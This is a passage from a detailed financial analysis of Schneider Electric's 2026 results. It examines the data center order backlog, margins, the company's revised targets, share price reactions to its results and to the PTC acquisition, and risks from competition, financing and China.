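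If the second quarter was similar and nothing else changed, the backlog reached about €28–29 billion by the end of September. That is roughly eight months of revenue, only slightly more than at the end of 2025, because sales have also grown.

Blum said in October that the new data center orders were improving visibility for 2027 and 2028, ABC Bourse and La Télé reported. Visibility here means Schneider already holds orders for delivery in those years. In February, the company had reported strong growth in the backlog due "in 2027 and beyond", without naming 2028.

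The longer horizon is good news for Schneider, but customers may be planning more data centers or may be ordering earlier because they fear an equipment shortage. An operator that orders in 2026 what it would normally have ordered in 2027 raises this year's demand and lowers next year's. Both kinds of order look the same in the backlog, and neither shows how much of 2028's revenue is already secure.

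### Multi-year supply agreements

Some operators go further and reserve several years' worth of equipment at once. In November 2025, Schneider announced agreements worth nearly $2.3 billion with two American companies. The larger was the $1.9 billion Switch contract. The other was a $373 million "supply capacity agreement" with Digital Realty, one of the world's largest colocation operators.

Under a supply capacity agreement, the customer reserves a share of a manufacturer's output and can usually decide later which site gets which equipment. The agreement gives the customer a place in the queue and lets the manufacturer buy parts and expand its factories with less risk that the equipment will go unsold.

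At the exchange rate of late 2025, the two agreements were worth almost €2 billion. If Schneider booked both in full by the end of 2025, they would account for about half of that year's €3.7 billion rise in Energy Management's backlog. It may have booked less, because a framework agreement can become a firm order in stages, as the customer commits to particular deliveries.

These orders have a modest effect on any one quarter. If Schneider delivered the Switch order evenly over two years, the order would add about €205 million a quarter, or 5% of current quarterly Systems sales.

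In June 2026, Schneider agreed to work with SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, on large AI data centers in France. Blum told analysts that Schneider would build a factory for prefabricated modules near the sites once construction gets going "in the coming years", according to the transcript published by Stock Alarm. The factory will therefore not affect revenue in 2026.

### Factories, parts and workers

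Schneider's factories and suppliers limit how fast it can deliver. Blum said in July that the company can add capacity in less than two years if it can see demand two to three years ahead. To forecast demand, it asks its roughly 200 data center customers how many gigawatts they plan to build, then checks the answers against its backlog and the deals it is negotiating.

Much of the expansion is in the United States, where Schneider plans to invest more than $700 million (about €600 million) through 2027, as Lo Nostro and Terroy reported for Reuters in October 2025. Over three years, that is about €200 million a year, a modest part of the group's spending on buildings and machinery. Schneider Electric's *Half-Year Financial Report* (2026) lists €500 million in purchases of property, plant and equipment for the first half of 2026 alone, down from €519 million a year earlier.

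This spending fell while orders were doubling, partly because factories from earlier rounds of investment were already producing. Schneider credited recent capacity investment for higher US volumes in late 2025.

Schneider is also outsourcing some of the work. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, will make prefabricated data center modules for it in North America. Blum said this raises capacity immediately and protects Schneider if the market slows, since it would own fewer idle factories.

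The supply of parts is a second limit. Blum expects shortages, including of memory chips, to hold back the market at some point, and said Schneider had increased its safety stocks. Inventories rose from €5,368 million to €6,254 million in the first half of 2026, but this is weak evidence of stockpiling for data centers. Schneider normally builds up inventory in the first half and, before currency effects, added even more in the first half of 2025.

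Labor is short too, and larger projects are harder to manage. On the July call, a Bernstein analyst said a close competitor had just described difficulties scaling up integrated systems. Blum conceded that this work was not easy but said Schneider's approach was working so far.

When Schneider expects to lose money on a long-term contract, it has to record the entire expected loss immediately. Its provisions for such losses rose from €104 million in June 2025 to €149 million in June 2026. The increase is worth watching, but the total covers all types of customers and is less than 1% of half-year revenue, so it does not suggest widespread trouble with data center projects.

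### Sites without power

Delays at customers' sites can also postpone deliveries. In parts of Europe and the United States, a grid connection for a large site can take years because the utility may first have to build substations and power lines.

In the third quarter of 2025, grid power was an obstacle in European countries other than France, according to Lo Nostro and Terroy. Blum has said that one of France's attractions for the SoftBank project is the power available from EDF, the state-owned utility.

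A construction delay at the customer's site does not always delay revenue. If Schneider records revenue on a contract gradually, it can keep doing so while it builds the equipment. IFRS 15 also allows a "bill-and-hold" sale, in which the manufacturer records the revenue while still storing the finished equipment. The customer must have a real reason for the arrangement, such as an unfinished building, and the equipment must be ready to ship, marked as the customer's and unavailable to anyone else. Otherwise, Schneider cannot record the revenue until delivery, and in either case it cannot commission the equipment until the site is ready.

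### What if a customer delays or cancels?

A customer's commitment usually becomes firmer as a project advances. A customer's forecast of the gigawatts it will build is not binding. A capacity reservation may carry a fee or a minimum purchase. A firm order normally requires payments at set points, such as signing, approval of the drawings and shipment. A customer that cancels a firm order usually owes the cost of work done and parts bought. The exact terms of Schneider's large data center contracts are not public.

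A postponed order stays in the backlog, and its revenue moves to a later period. Delays can push the backlog to a record even when new orders are flat. They are unlikely to be the main reason for the record backlog in 2026, since both new orders and deliveries have risen strongly.

A cancellation removes the undelivered part of an order from the backlog. If customers canceled a tenth of Energy Management's end-2025 backlog, or €2.1 billion, and those orders had been due evenly over two years, the division would lose about 3% of its annual revenue in each year, not counting cancellation fees or replacement orders.

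Schneider could easily replace a cancelled order while other customers are waiting for equipment. It could sell a standard UPS to the next buyer in the queue, but a module designed for one operator's building would be harder to sell to someone else. In a general downturn, the queue would shrink and cancellation fees would matter much more.

The risk also depends on how many customers share the backlog. No customer provides more than 10% of Schneider's revenue, but 10% is about €4 billion a year, more than twice the value of the Switch contract. That figure also covers only past sales. Blum said that a few of the 200 data center customers represent a large part of the opportunity, so the backlog may be more concentrated than revenue has been.

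## What does the growth do to profit and to the company's targets?

In the first half of 2026, Schneider kept about 28 cents of each additional euro of organic revenue as adjusted EBITA. A year earlier, it kept an average of 18 cents per euro of sales. The first-half profit figures are the latest because the third-quarter report contains none.

Adjusted EBITA for the half was €4,093 million on revenue of €21,226 million, a margin of 19.3%, up from 18.2%. Schneider Electric reported that this profit rose 16.6% in euros and 22.1% organically. Analysts had expected about €3.8 billion, according to Reuters, so the result was almost 8% higher than forecast.

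### Where the extra profit came from

Schneider Electric breaks down the change from one year to the next as follows.

| Cause | Effect on adjusted EBITA (€ million) |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 3,510 |
| Higher sales volume | +987 |
| Industrial productivity | +535 |
| Net price (price increases minus raw material and tariff costs) | −154 |
| Inflation in factory wages and other production costs, net of lower R&D | −31 |
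| Support function costs | −377 |
| Mix | −148 |
| Currencies | −173 |
| Acquisitions, disposals and other items | −56 |
| First half of 2026 | 4,093 |

The volume figure of €987 million is the profit on additional equipment, before any change in prices or costs. Organic revenue grew by about €2.6 billion, of which €280 million came from higher prices on Products. The volume figure is 42.4% of the remaining €2,330 million or so. Schneider's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was also 42.4% in the first half of 2025. The volume figure therefore seems to be calculated as if the new sales were as profitable as the average sale a year earlier. They were less profitable, and the mix line corrects for the difference.

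Industrial productivity means making the same goods at lower cost. Schneider attributed its €535 million in savings to technical improvements, negotiations with suppliers, and higher output per worker in factories where it had already invested. Without these savings, the gross margin would have fallen to about 40%. The gain looked large partly because productivity had been weak in the first half of 2025, and the company warned that the comparison would be harder in the second half.

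Support function costs are mainly selling, administration and research. Inflation added €129 million to them, and new investment, mostly in research and software, added €160 million. Job cuts and other savings reduced them by €182 million. Bonuses and small items added the remaining €271 million, so part of the increase resulted from the good half-year and would shrink in a bad one.

### Why higher prices did not protect the margin

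Price increases on Products brought in €280 million, but raw materials cost €330 million more because copper and silver had become more expensive. Tariffs cost another €104 million net. Schneider received some tariff refunds near the end of June, which also helped the gross margin, but it did not say how large they were.

The shortfall of €154 million was only 0.7% of revenue, yet Schneider Electric calculates that net price lowered the gross margin by 1.2 percentage points. The margin fell by more because it is gross profit divided by revenue, and a price increase also raises revenue. Suppose a breaker sells for €100 and costs €58 to make, for a gross margin of 42%. If copper adds €5 to the cost and Schneider adds €5 to the price, it still earns €42, but on a sale of €105, so the margin drops to 40%.

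To keep its margin at 42.4%, Schneider would have had to raise prices by about €1.74 for every euro of extra cost. Material and tariff costs rose by €434 million, so it would have needed about €750 million of price increases, well over twice what it achieved.

In July the company said it expected net price to be "positive in value" in the second half. This means price increases should more than cover the extra costs in euros, though they may not raise the margin.

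### Why data center systems earn a lower gross margin

A data center project includes batteries, steel enclosures and other parts that Schneider buys and resells, and it takes many hours of engineering and assembly. A hyperscaler placing a large order can also bargain harder than an electrician buying a box of breakers. All of this reduces the gross margin on Systems.

Schneider does not publish a gross margin for each type of sale, but the mix figure allows a rough estimate of the difference. If Systems made up about a third of revenue, their sales grew by roughly €500 million more than they would have at the group's 14% rate. The company attributed the €148 million mix effect mainly to this faster growth. On that basis, each euro of sales that shifted toward Systems brought in about 30 cents less gross profit.

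That would put the gross margin at about 22% on Systems and 52% on everything else. The true gap may be smaller, because the mix effect also includes shifts among products and regions. If Systems caused only three-quarters of the mix effect, the gap would be about 22 percentage points.

Changes in the sales mix lowered the group's gross margin by 0.7 points in the first half. Productivity gains more than offset this, and the margin rose slightly to 42.5%.

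### Why the operating margin still rose

Almost all of the improvement in the operating margin came from support costs. They grew 8.3% organically while revenue grew 14.0%, so they fell from 24.3% of revenue to 23.2%. If they had grown as fast as revenue, they would have been about €260 million higher and the adjusted EBITA margin would have been about 18.1%, slightly below its level a year earlier.

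Part of this is ordinary operating leverage, because overhead such as accounting does not have to grow by 14% for a company to sell 14% more equipment. Systems probably help too. Schneider Electric said that their effect on the gross margin "is mitigated at the adjusted EBITA level", which suggests that they need less support per euro of sales.

An example with invented support costs shows how this could work. At the margins estimated above, €10 million in sales of prefabricated power modules would bring €2.2 million of gross profit, and €10 million in sales of breakers would bring €5.2 million. The modules may need one sales team and one contract, costing €0.4 million. The breakers need distributors' representatives, marketing, warehouses and a catalogue of thousands of items, which might cost €3.2 million. Schneider would then earn €1.8 million on the modules and €2.0 million on the breakers,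 so the gap in margins would narrow from 30 percentage points to two after support costs.

Both businesses' results support this explanation. Energy Management had an unfavorable mix, but its adjusted EBITA margin rose from 21.5% to 22.4%. Industrial Automation had a favorable mix, but its adjusted EBITA margin rose less, from 13.7% to 14.0%, and its gross margin fell slightly. Energy Management provided €545 million of the group's €583 million increase in adjusted EBITA, and the boom has so far made Schneider more profitable as well as larger.

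Operating leverage also reduces margins when revenue grows more slowly than costs. If support costs kept growing 8% a year while revenue growth fell to 5%, their share of revenue would rise by about 0.7 percentage points in a year. That would cancel more than half of the margin gain from the first half, unless Schneider cut its spending.

### Three targets in eight months

Schneider's main target is a growth rate for adjusted EBITA. It also gives ranges for revenue growth and margin to show how it expects to reach that target. All figures in the table are organic and cover full-year 2026.

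| Date of target | Revenue growth | Increase in adjusted EBITA margin | Adjusted EBITA growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | 7% to 10% | 50 to 80 basis points | 10% to 15% |
| July 30 | 10% to 13% | 70 to 100 basis points | 14% to 19% |
| October 16 | 12% to 14% | 100 to 120 basis points | 18% to 21% |

The target range for profit growth follows from the ranges for revenue growth and margin. At the low end of the October target, revenue grows 12% and the margin rises 1.0 point from 18.7% in 2025, a relative increase of 5.3%. Multiplying 1.12 by 1.053 gives 1.18, or 18% growth in profit. The profit measure is adjusted EBITA, which deducts depreciation, although some press accounts, including the one on KSL, describe it as earnings before depreciation.

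The February profit target for 2026, set in Schneider Electric's *Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), required only a normal year of progress under the company's long-term plan. Quartr's *Schneider Electric (SU) Q3 2025 earnings summary* lists that plan's goals as revenue growth of 7% to 10% a year and 250 basis points of additional margin by 2030. Under the October target, 2026 alone would deliver 40% to 48% of the planned margin gain.

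Schneider left the target unchanged in April, although first-quarter growth of 11.2% was already above the top of the revenue range. Blum referred at the time to a "more uncertain environment". When he raised the target again in October, he cited the company's results, order backlog and market positions, according to Radiocor.

The October target implies an adjusted EBITA margin of 19.7% to 19.9% for the year, according to Quartr, compared with 19.4% to 19.7% under the July target. These margins include currency effects and completed acquisitions, so they exclude PTC and Cognite, an industrial software company that Schneider agreed in June to buy for $3.1 billion. If currencies reduce revenue by about as much as the company predicted in July, adjusted EBITA would be €8.8 billion to €9.0 billion. The second-half margin would then have to be a little over 20%, up from 19.3% in the second half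 of 2025.

Not all of that improvement will reach net income, because adjusted EBITA excludes restructuring costs, which Schneider expects to total about €450 million in 2026. The company had spent €127 million of that by the end of June, which leaves about €320 million for the second half.

Restructuring costs should fall after 2026. The €287 million spent in 2025 and the €450 million expected in 2026 would include €440 million to €540 million beyond normal restructuring costs. Schneider planned €500 million of these extra costs through 2027, so little should remain for that year.

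### What the target leaves for the fourth quarter

Revenue grew 15.0% organically in the first nine months, faster than the 12% to 14% Schneider expects for the year. The target therefore implies slower growth in the fourth quarter.

Growth of 15.0% on the €29,057 million of revenue from the first nine months of 2025 adds about €4,360 million. Growth of 12% on the full year's €40,152 million would add about €4,820 million. Making up the difference of €460 million would take fourth-quarter growth of about 4% on the €11,095 million that Schneider Electric reported for the fourth quarter of 2025. The next table repeats the calculation for other outcomes. The calculations exclude currency effects, which change the results by only a few tenths of a point.

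| Organic growth in 2026 as a whole | Implied growth in the fourth quarter |
|---|---|
| 12% (bottom of the target) | 4% |
| 13% | 8% |
| 14% (top of the target) | 11% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 15.5% | 17%, the same as in the third quarter |

Even the top of the range would be a marked slowdown from 16.9%. Investors noticed that the company had not promised more, and the shares fell that day, according to the headline of BFM Bourse's *Trimestre record, perspectives relevées, plus grosse acquisition de son histoire*.

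### A slowdown, a harder comparison or caution?

The comparison with a stronger fourth quarter in 2025 explains only a small part of the gap. Revenue grew 9.0% organically in the third quarter of 2025 and 10.7% in the fourth. If growth over two years stayed at 27%, as in the third quarter of 2026, revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 would still grow about 15%.

The fourth quarter faces a harder year-earlier comparison in Systems than in the group as a whole. Systems made up 34% of revenue in 2025, or about €13.7 billion. Subtracting estimates for the first three quarters leaves roughly €4.2 billion for the fourth, when Schneider delivered many data center projects. Systems sales were about €4.0 billion in each of the last two quarters. Staying at that level would mean a small decline from a year earlier, and growing 22% again would require about €5.1 billion. Schneider has the orders, but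 it would have to finish over 25% more work than in the third quarter.

There is also some evidence that growth in North America has stopped accelerating. KSL reported that China & East Asia led the group's growth in the third quarter. The earlier estimate put growth in Energy Management sales at about 25% in both regions, so China & East Asia's lead suggests that North America grew no faster than it did in the second quarter, when it grew 24.8%.

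Management expects sales to grow in all regions and end-markets, according to Quartr, and the record backlog supports that. The main danger Schneider has named is the conflict in the Middle East, which trend also mentioned in October. The region is a small market for Schneider, but in July the company warned that the conflict could disrupt supply chains and raise inflation everywhere.

Caution best explains most of the gap, because Schneider's recent revenue forecasts have been too low. In October 2025, it told investors to expect growth in the lower half of its 7% to 10% range for that year, as RTTNews' *Schneider Electric Q3 Revenues Up* reported. Revenue grew 8.9%, in the upper half of the range. The July 2026 target implied growth of 6% to 12% in the second half of the year, but revenue grew 16.9% in the third quarter.

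The October increase was also smaller than it looked, because Schneider added the unexpectedly strong third quarter to its forecast without becoming more optimistic about the fourth. The middle of the July target implied 9% growth in the second half, while the middle of the October target implies 8% in the fourth quarter. Keeping the July range of 10% to 13% would have implied fourth-quarter growth of between −3% and 8%. With a record backlog, the lower part of that range was no longer credible, so the company had to raise its target.

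The low end of the new range looks especially cautious. With a modest gain from currencies, 4% organic growth would bring fourth-quarter revenue to about €11.7 billion, only 2% more than in the third quarter. In 2025, revenue rose 14% between the same two quarters. Growth of 11% would bring fourth-quarter revenue to about €12.6 billion, still a smaller increase from the third quarter than in 2025.

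Growth somewhat above 11% therefore seems more likely than growth near 4%, though late deliveries of a few large projects could change this. Growth of 12% or 13% would be slower than in the third quarter but would still exceed the target. Growth below 8% would be harder to explain by the comparison with 2025, and would raise the question of whether Schneider's factories or its customers' building sites were holding back deliveries. Quartr lists February 18, 2027 as the date of the full-year results.

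## How long can the demand last, and why did the shares fall?

Schneider's shares opened higher on October 16, 2026, but then fell, even though revenue had beaten forecasts and the company had raised its targets. They were down 1.03% by about 10:30 a.m., according to EasyBourse's *Le CAC 40 poursuit sa série, Schneider Electric ne convainc pas* (2026), while the CAC 40, an index of 40 large French companies that includes Schneider, was up 0.19%. The index closed 0.28% higher, according to ABC Bourse's *La Bourse de Paris finit la semaine sur une note positive* (2026).

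The wider market does not explain the fall. European shares rose that day, which ABC Bourse's *L'Europe finit en hausse, se distinguant de Wall Street* (2026) attributed to easing worries about debt financing. Schneider's shares had also fallen the day before, October 15, along with Legrand, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics and other AI-related shares, while the CAC 40 rose nearly 0.8%, according to BFM Bourse's *Malgré le repli des valeurs liées à l'IA*.

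Shares in another supplier, the German chip production equipment maker Aixtron, also came under pressure that morning despite sharply higher orders, according to finanzen.ch's *Schneider Electric-Aktie dennoch tiefer* (2026). Schneider's shares had also fallen to €251.35 after its third-quarter results a year earlier, RTTNews reported.

Two banks kept their price targets, or estimates of what a share should be worth in about a year, after the results. Jefferies kept a "Buy" rating and a target of €323, according to dpa-AFX's *JEFFERIES stuft SCHNEIDER ELECTRIC auf 'Buy'* (2026). JPMorgan kept "Neutral" and €310, according to dpa-AFX's *JPMORGAN stuft SCHNEIDER ELECTRIC auf 'Neutral'* (2026). The shares traded at about €255 that morning, based on finanzen.ch's price in Swiss francs, so even JPMorgan's target was 22% higher. JPMorgan rates a share against others that the same analyst covers,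 so it can rate a share "Neutral" and still expect a large gain.

### What one good quarter is worth to shareholders

A share's price depends on many years of future profit, so one strong quarter adds very little by itself. Third-quarter revenue was about €330 million above the consensus. If Schneider kept 28 cents of each extra euro as adjusted EBITA, as it did in the first half, the extra revenue would add about €90 million of profit. The company expects a tax rate of 23% to 25% for 2026, according to Quartr, so about €70 million would remain after tax. Schneider has roughly 570 million shares, so the gain would be about 12 cents a share.

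The higher profit target could matter much more. Its midpoint rose from 16.5% to 19.5% growth, which adds about €225 million to adjusted EBITA, or €170 million after tax. At €255 a share, Schneider Electric was worth about €145 billion. That is 29 times 2026 earnings if net income for the year is about €5 billion, twice the €2.5 billion reported for the first half. If the extra €170 million recurred every year and investors paid the same multiple for it, the company would be worth about €5 billion more, a gain of 3.4%.

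Schneider's shares fell even though it raised its July target. Investors may already have expected the increase, since the July target had come to look too low. They may also have doubted that the extra profit would last, and the new target did imply slower growth in the fourth quarter.

### The purchase of PTC did more damage

The shares fell much less on October 16 than on October 5, when Schneider announced its agreement to buy PTC, an American maker of engineering software. They lost 10% that day, according to ABC Bourse's *L'Europe a terminé dans le vert* (2026). ABC Bourse put PTC's enterprise value at $23.7 billion, or about €21.1 billion. This is higher than the $22.6 billion purchase price in other accounts, presumably because enterprise value includes net debt.

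| Date | Share price | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | €251.35 | Third-quarter results for 2025 |
| July 16, 2026 | €261.45 | Two weeks before the first increase in the 2026 targets |
| September 1, 2026 | €289.80 | Five weeks before the PTC announcement |
| October 16, 2026 | About €255 | Third-quarter results for 2026 |

The July and September prices come from Trading Economics' *Schneider Electric Stock Price Hits 4-week Low* (2026). The shares fell 12% between September 1 and October 16, and a single 10% drop accounts for nearly all of that. The mid-October price was lower than the price before the first target increase in July.

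A 10% drop took roughly €16 billion off Schneider's market value, about three-quarters of what PTC would cost. A buyer's shares often fall after a large deal because investors think the price is too high or expect the company to borrow heavily. Some investors may also have bought Schneider for its data center business and not wanted more software. dpa-AFX reported that Jefferies kept its "Buy" rating that day with a target of €289, and Jefferies had raised the target to €323 by the time of the results.

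AI-related shares fell sharply in November and early December 2026 because investors had begun to question the data center boom. Schneider was exposed to that sell-off, though its shares had fallen on October 5 for a different reason.

### How much growth did the price assume?

In mid-October, investors were already paying about 14% less for each euro of Schneider's annual operating profit than a year before. The share price had risen only about 1% since the results of October 2025, while the 2026 target implied adjusted EBITA about 18% higher than in 2025. Part of the 14% drop reflects the PTC deal, and part may reflect doubts about how long the growth can last.

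The price still depended on several more years of growth. If investors want the shares to gain 7% a year for five years, excluding dividends, the price would have to reach about €358.

| Price investors pay in 2031, as a multiple of earnings | Earnings per share needed | Annual growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | €12.30 | 7% |
| 25 | €14.30 | 10% |
| 20 | €17.90 | 15% |

Schneider's long-term plan of 7% to 10% annual revenue growth and higher margins would raise adjusted EBITA by about 10% to 13% a year. That would be enough to justify the October share price if investors were still paying 25 times earnings in 2031, but not if they were paying 20. The price therefore required Schneider to meet its plan, but did not require data center orders to keep doubling. The plan would be difficult to meet if data center sales fell for long.

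### Why equipment sales can fall while data centers keep growing

Operators buy most of a site's power and cooling equipment when they build it. Schneider's sales therefore depend mainly on how many megawatts customers add each year, and much less on how many they already run. Suppose customers start with 1,000 megawatts and build as follows.

| Year | Megawatts built | Total at end of year | Growth in total | Growth in equipment sales |
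|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,200 | 20% | |
| 2 | 300 | 1,500 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 1,800 | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 240 | 2,040 | 13% | −20% |

In the fourth year, customers run more data centers than ever and are still adding them quickly, but the equipment makers' sales fall by a fifth. A correct forecast that AI will need far more computing in 2030 can therefore be of little use to investors in predicting Schneider's growth. Maintenance and replacement offset some of the drop, since batteries wear out within years and large equipment within decades, but most of the equipment from this boom will not need replacing soon.

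Customers' spending announcements also need careful reading, because the hyperscalers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta publish capital spending in dollars, and much of that money buys chips. If a company raises its budget from $100 billion to $130 billion only because chips cost more, it needs no additional switchgear. Schneider gains when the budget pays for more megawatts of capacity or more equipment per megawatt.

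Schneider receives only a small share of data center spending. Its entire data center revenue in 2025, including sales to colocation operators and all other customers, was probably between $11 billion and $14 billion. That is 5% to 7% of the nearly $200 billion that Facilities Dive said hyperscalers alone could spend that year. A customer short of money would save little by buying cheaper breakers and much more by postponing a whole site, in which case Schneider and the chip supplier would both lose their orders.

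### Do orders for 2028 settle the question?

Schneider already holds data center orders for delivery in 2027 and 2028. These orders are the best evidence that demand will last, because they are commitments from customers rather than market forecasts.

Schneider's existing data center orders cannot fill both 2027 and 2028. Data centers might account for 50% to 60% of the backlog of about €28 billion, though that share is a guess. Their orders would then be worth €14 billion to €17 billion. Schneider was probably delivering €3.3 billion to €3.9 billion a quarter to data centers, so those orders would last about a year at the current pace. Some orders run into 2028 only because Schneider will deliver others much sooner. Sales in late 2027 and 2028 still depend heavily on orders that customers have yet to place.

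Customers' own plans extend further. Schneider regularly asks about them, so it knows more than most outsiders, but the plans are not binding, and several operators may be planning capacity for the same future users. If five companies each expect to win 30% of a market, their plans add up to 150% of it. Some of the planned sites would then be unnecessary even if the market grew as forecast.

Operators also have a reason to keep building when they are unsure about demand. A cloud company with too little capacity can lose customers to a rival for years, while one with too much can slow its next project and let demand catch up. This helps explain why spending can stay high longer than cautious investors expect. It also means several companies may cut back together once they see they have enough capacity.

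### What would a slowdown do to Schneider?

In the table, data centers are assumed to provide 30% of the company's revenue. The effect on the whole company depends on what happens to the other 70%.

| Growth in data center sales | Group growth if other sales grow 3% | If other sales grow 6% | If other sales grow 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
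| −20% | −4% | −2% | 0% |

Schneider would still reach the bottom of its long-term range if data center growth dropped from about 35% to 10%, provided other sales grew 6%. If data center sales stopped growing, the company would miss that range even with 9% growth elsewhere.

A 20% decline in data center sales would reduce Schneider's annual revenue by about €2.7 billion at the 2026 level. If the company lost 28 cents of adjusted EBITA with each euro of lost revenue, its profit would fall by about €750 million, or more than 8%. The loss could be smaller because data center systems have a lower gross margin than other sales, or larger if factories stood idle. The decline would hurt the company but not endanger it. The shares could fall by a larger percentage than profit, because investors would probably also pay a lower multiple for profits that had stopped growing.

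### The few customers who matter most

A few of Schneider's roughly 200 data center customers represent a large part of its opportunity. If one of them provided 8% of group revenue, or €3.6 billion a year, and halved its purchases, Schneider would lose €1.8 billion, or 4% of its revenue, which is about half a normal year's growth.

While equipment is scarce, Schneider can offer the freed production slots to someone else, and newer AI companies have widened its customer base.

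Having 200 customers protects Schneider well against trouble at one company, but much less against disappointment with AI in general, because those customers may all depend on demand for AI. A new AI company may rent computing from a colocation operator whose largest tenant may be a hyperscaler. If AI services brought in less money than expected, all three would need fewer sites.

### How much depends on borrowed money?

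The large cloud companies can pay for much of their construction from profits. Colocation operators and young AI companies rely more on borrowing or selling shares, which makes their plans more sensitive to interest rates and investors' mood. According to ABC Bourse, bond markets were already tense, partly because of the French budget deficit, when Schneider announced the PTC deal.

Higher interest rates can sharply reduce a developer's return. Suppose a data center costs €1 billion, of which the owner borrows €800 million and supplies €200 million. The site earns €90 million a year after running costs. At 6% interest, the owner pays €48 million and keeps €42 million, a return of 21% on its own money. At 8%, it pays €64 million and keeps €26 million, or 13%. The next project then looks much less attractive, even though demand for computing hasn't changed, and lenders may also ask the owner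 to put in more of its own money.

A fall in share prices makes it harder for companies to raise money by selling new shares, so the sell-off late in 2026 could eventually reduce Schneider's orders. Developers usually arrange money before they order expensive equipment, and projects already under construction are costly to abandon because an unfinished building earns nothing. Tighter financing should therefore reduce new orders first, while sales continue from older ones.

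The strongest customers could also take over some projects that weaker ones give up. A hyperscaler might buy or lease a half-built site with a grid connection, and Schneider would then deliver the same equipment to a different owner. Hyperscalers will do this only while they want more capacity, so how long the boom lasts depends on them.

### Opposition to new data centers

Residents object to data centers because of noise, water use, land use and fear of higher electricity bills. Local authorities can refuse a permit, and regulators can make operators pay for new power lines. Opposition matters most in places that already have many data centers, where operators would otherwise prefer to expand because the networks and workers are there.

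When one county refuses a data center, the developer often builds it elsewhere, and Schneider sells in all the likely places. Operators that install their own generators or batteries to relieve the grid need more of Schneider's equipment, because they need switchgear and controls to connect them. But moving a site can delay a project by a year or more, on top of the wait for grid power. Wide restrictions in the United States would be harder for Schneider to avoid, because North America provides about 40% of its revenue.

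### Is Schneider gaining on its rivals?

Strong demand attracts competition, and Schneider's main rivals can supply many of the same parts of a data center. The companies' other products differ greatly, so their overall growth rates are hard to compare.

| Company | Data center equipment it sells | Other large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv (United States) | UPS units, cooling, busways, prefabricated modules | Few, mainly equipment for telecoms and industrial sites |
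| Eaton (Ireland, run largely from the United States) | Switchgear, UPS units, busways | Equipment for utilities, buildings and aircraft |
| ABB (Switzerland) | Switchgear, breakers, UPS units | Motors, drives and process automation |
| Siemens (Germany) | Switchgear, busways, building controls | Factory automation, software and trains |
| Legrand (France) | Busways, racks, rack power units | Switches and sockets for homes and offices |

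Schneider's data center sales probably grew 34% to 43% in the third quarter of 2026, so a rival's data center sales would have to grow about 38% to keep up. For a company that sells only to data centers, that means 38% growth overall. If its other businesses grew 8%, a company that made 80% of its sales to data centers would need 32% overall, and one that made 20% would need 14%. Vertiv could therefore report much faster growth than Schneider without taking any business from it, while Legrand or Siemens could report slower growth and still be gaining market share.

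Comparing orders is even less reliable. Schneider's data center orders at least doubled in the quarter, but this does not show that it gained market share, because the whole market may have grown just as fast. One large contract can also completely change a supplier's order growth for a quarter. Comparing a full year of orders would be more reliable, provided that each company counted only firm commitments.

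Competition will probably matter more once equipment is no longer scarce. While customers wait for deliveries, suppliers have little need to cut prices. But Schneider can add capacity in less than two years, and its rivals are presumably expanding too. If the new factories open just as construction levels off, suppliers will have to compete for fewer orders.

Price cuts would sharply reduce profit because the gross margin on Systems is already low. At the 22% estimated earlier, a project that sells for €100 earns €22 of gross profit, and a 5% price cut would reduce that to €17, a drop of 23%. Schneider's best defense is to be hard to replace, because operators do not like to change a proven design in the middle of a building program and Schneider can maintain what it has installed. A hyperscaler can still weaken that advantage by approving two or three suppliers for every design.

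The move to 800-volt direct current in data centers is a slower threat. It could displace some UPS units and low-voltage switchgear, but NVIDIA plans the most disruptive version for 2029, after the years that Schneider's current orders cover.

### Can the rest of the business carry the company?

Sales outside data centers probably grew about 9% in the third quarter, which is the best argument that Schneider would cope with a slowdown. tEDmag's *Schneider Electric Delivers Strong Half Year Results* (2026) reports that Olivier Blum emphasized the breadth of the company's growth in July, citing strong demand for electrification, automation and digital products.

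The European economy was also improving. S&P Global's index of private-sector activity in the euro area rose from 52 in August to 53.1 in September, according to ABC Bourse. Any figure above 50 means activity is growing, and this was the fastest growth in more than three years. A lasting recovery would help Industrial Automation, the division that has benefited least from data centers, because Europe is its largest region.

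Growth of 9% may be hard to sustain, however. Higher prices accounted for perhaps a quarter of it, and the recovery in factory automation started from a weak base. Some customers outside data centers, especially chip factories, depend on the same boom. If AI companies bought fewer processors, orders from those factories would fall at about the same time as orders from data centers. If data center construction slowed, a growth rate closer to 6% would be a safer assumption.

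The PTC purchase could make Schneider's revenue steadier if it goes through, because engineering software companies earn much of their money from subscriptions. But the €21.1 billion price is high, equal to more than four years of Schneider's current net income.

### Risks in China

China & East Asia provided 18% of Schneider's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and China alone provided less. If the region's growth had been zero that quarter instead of nearly 20%, the group's growth would have been about 3.5 percentage points lower.

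Local manufacturers are one reason growth could slow. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Kehua make UPS units, and many others make breakers and switchgear. They are close to their customers and can often charge less. Schneider Electric reported falling prices in China in late 2025, which is consistent with strong competition, although prices were weak across much of the Chinese economy. If a supplier sells 20% more units at prices 5% lower, its revenue rises 14%, but its profit on each unit falls by the full amount of the price cut.

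Rivals have not stopped Schneider from growing in China & East Asia so far. Organic growth in the region rose from 14.2% in the first quarter, according to Schneider Electric, to about 20% in the second, and the region led the group in the third. But sales in Japan and Southeast Asia contributed to this growth, so it does not prove that Schneider is holding its position in China.

Trade restrictions could reduce Schneider's sales in China. If American export controls or Chinese rules made advanced AI chips harder to obtain, Chinese operators might build fewer AI data centers and need less power equipment. Chinese customers could also be pressed to choose domestic suppliers, particularly for banks, telecoms networks and other sensitive sites. Schneider's French ownership may give it an advantage over American rivals, and its local factories protect it from some tariffs, but neither would help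 much against a rule that favored Chinese-owned companies.

Restrictions could also move demand instead of reducing it. Chinese technology companies that cannot run certain chips at home may rent computing in Southeast Asia, where Schneider also sells equipment. In that case, the region as a whole could keep growing while sales in China slowed.

### Risks from the Middle East conflict

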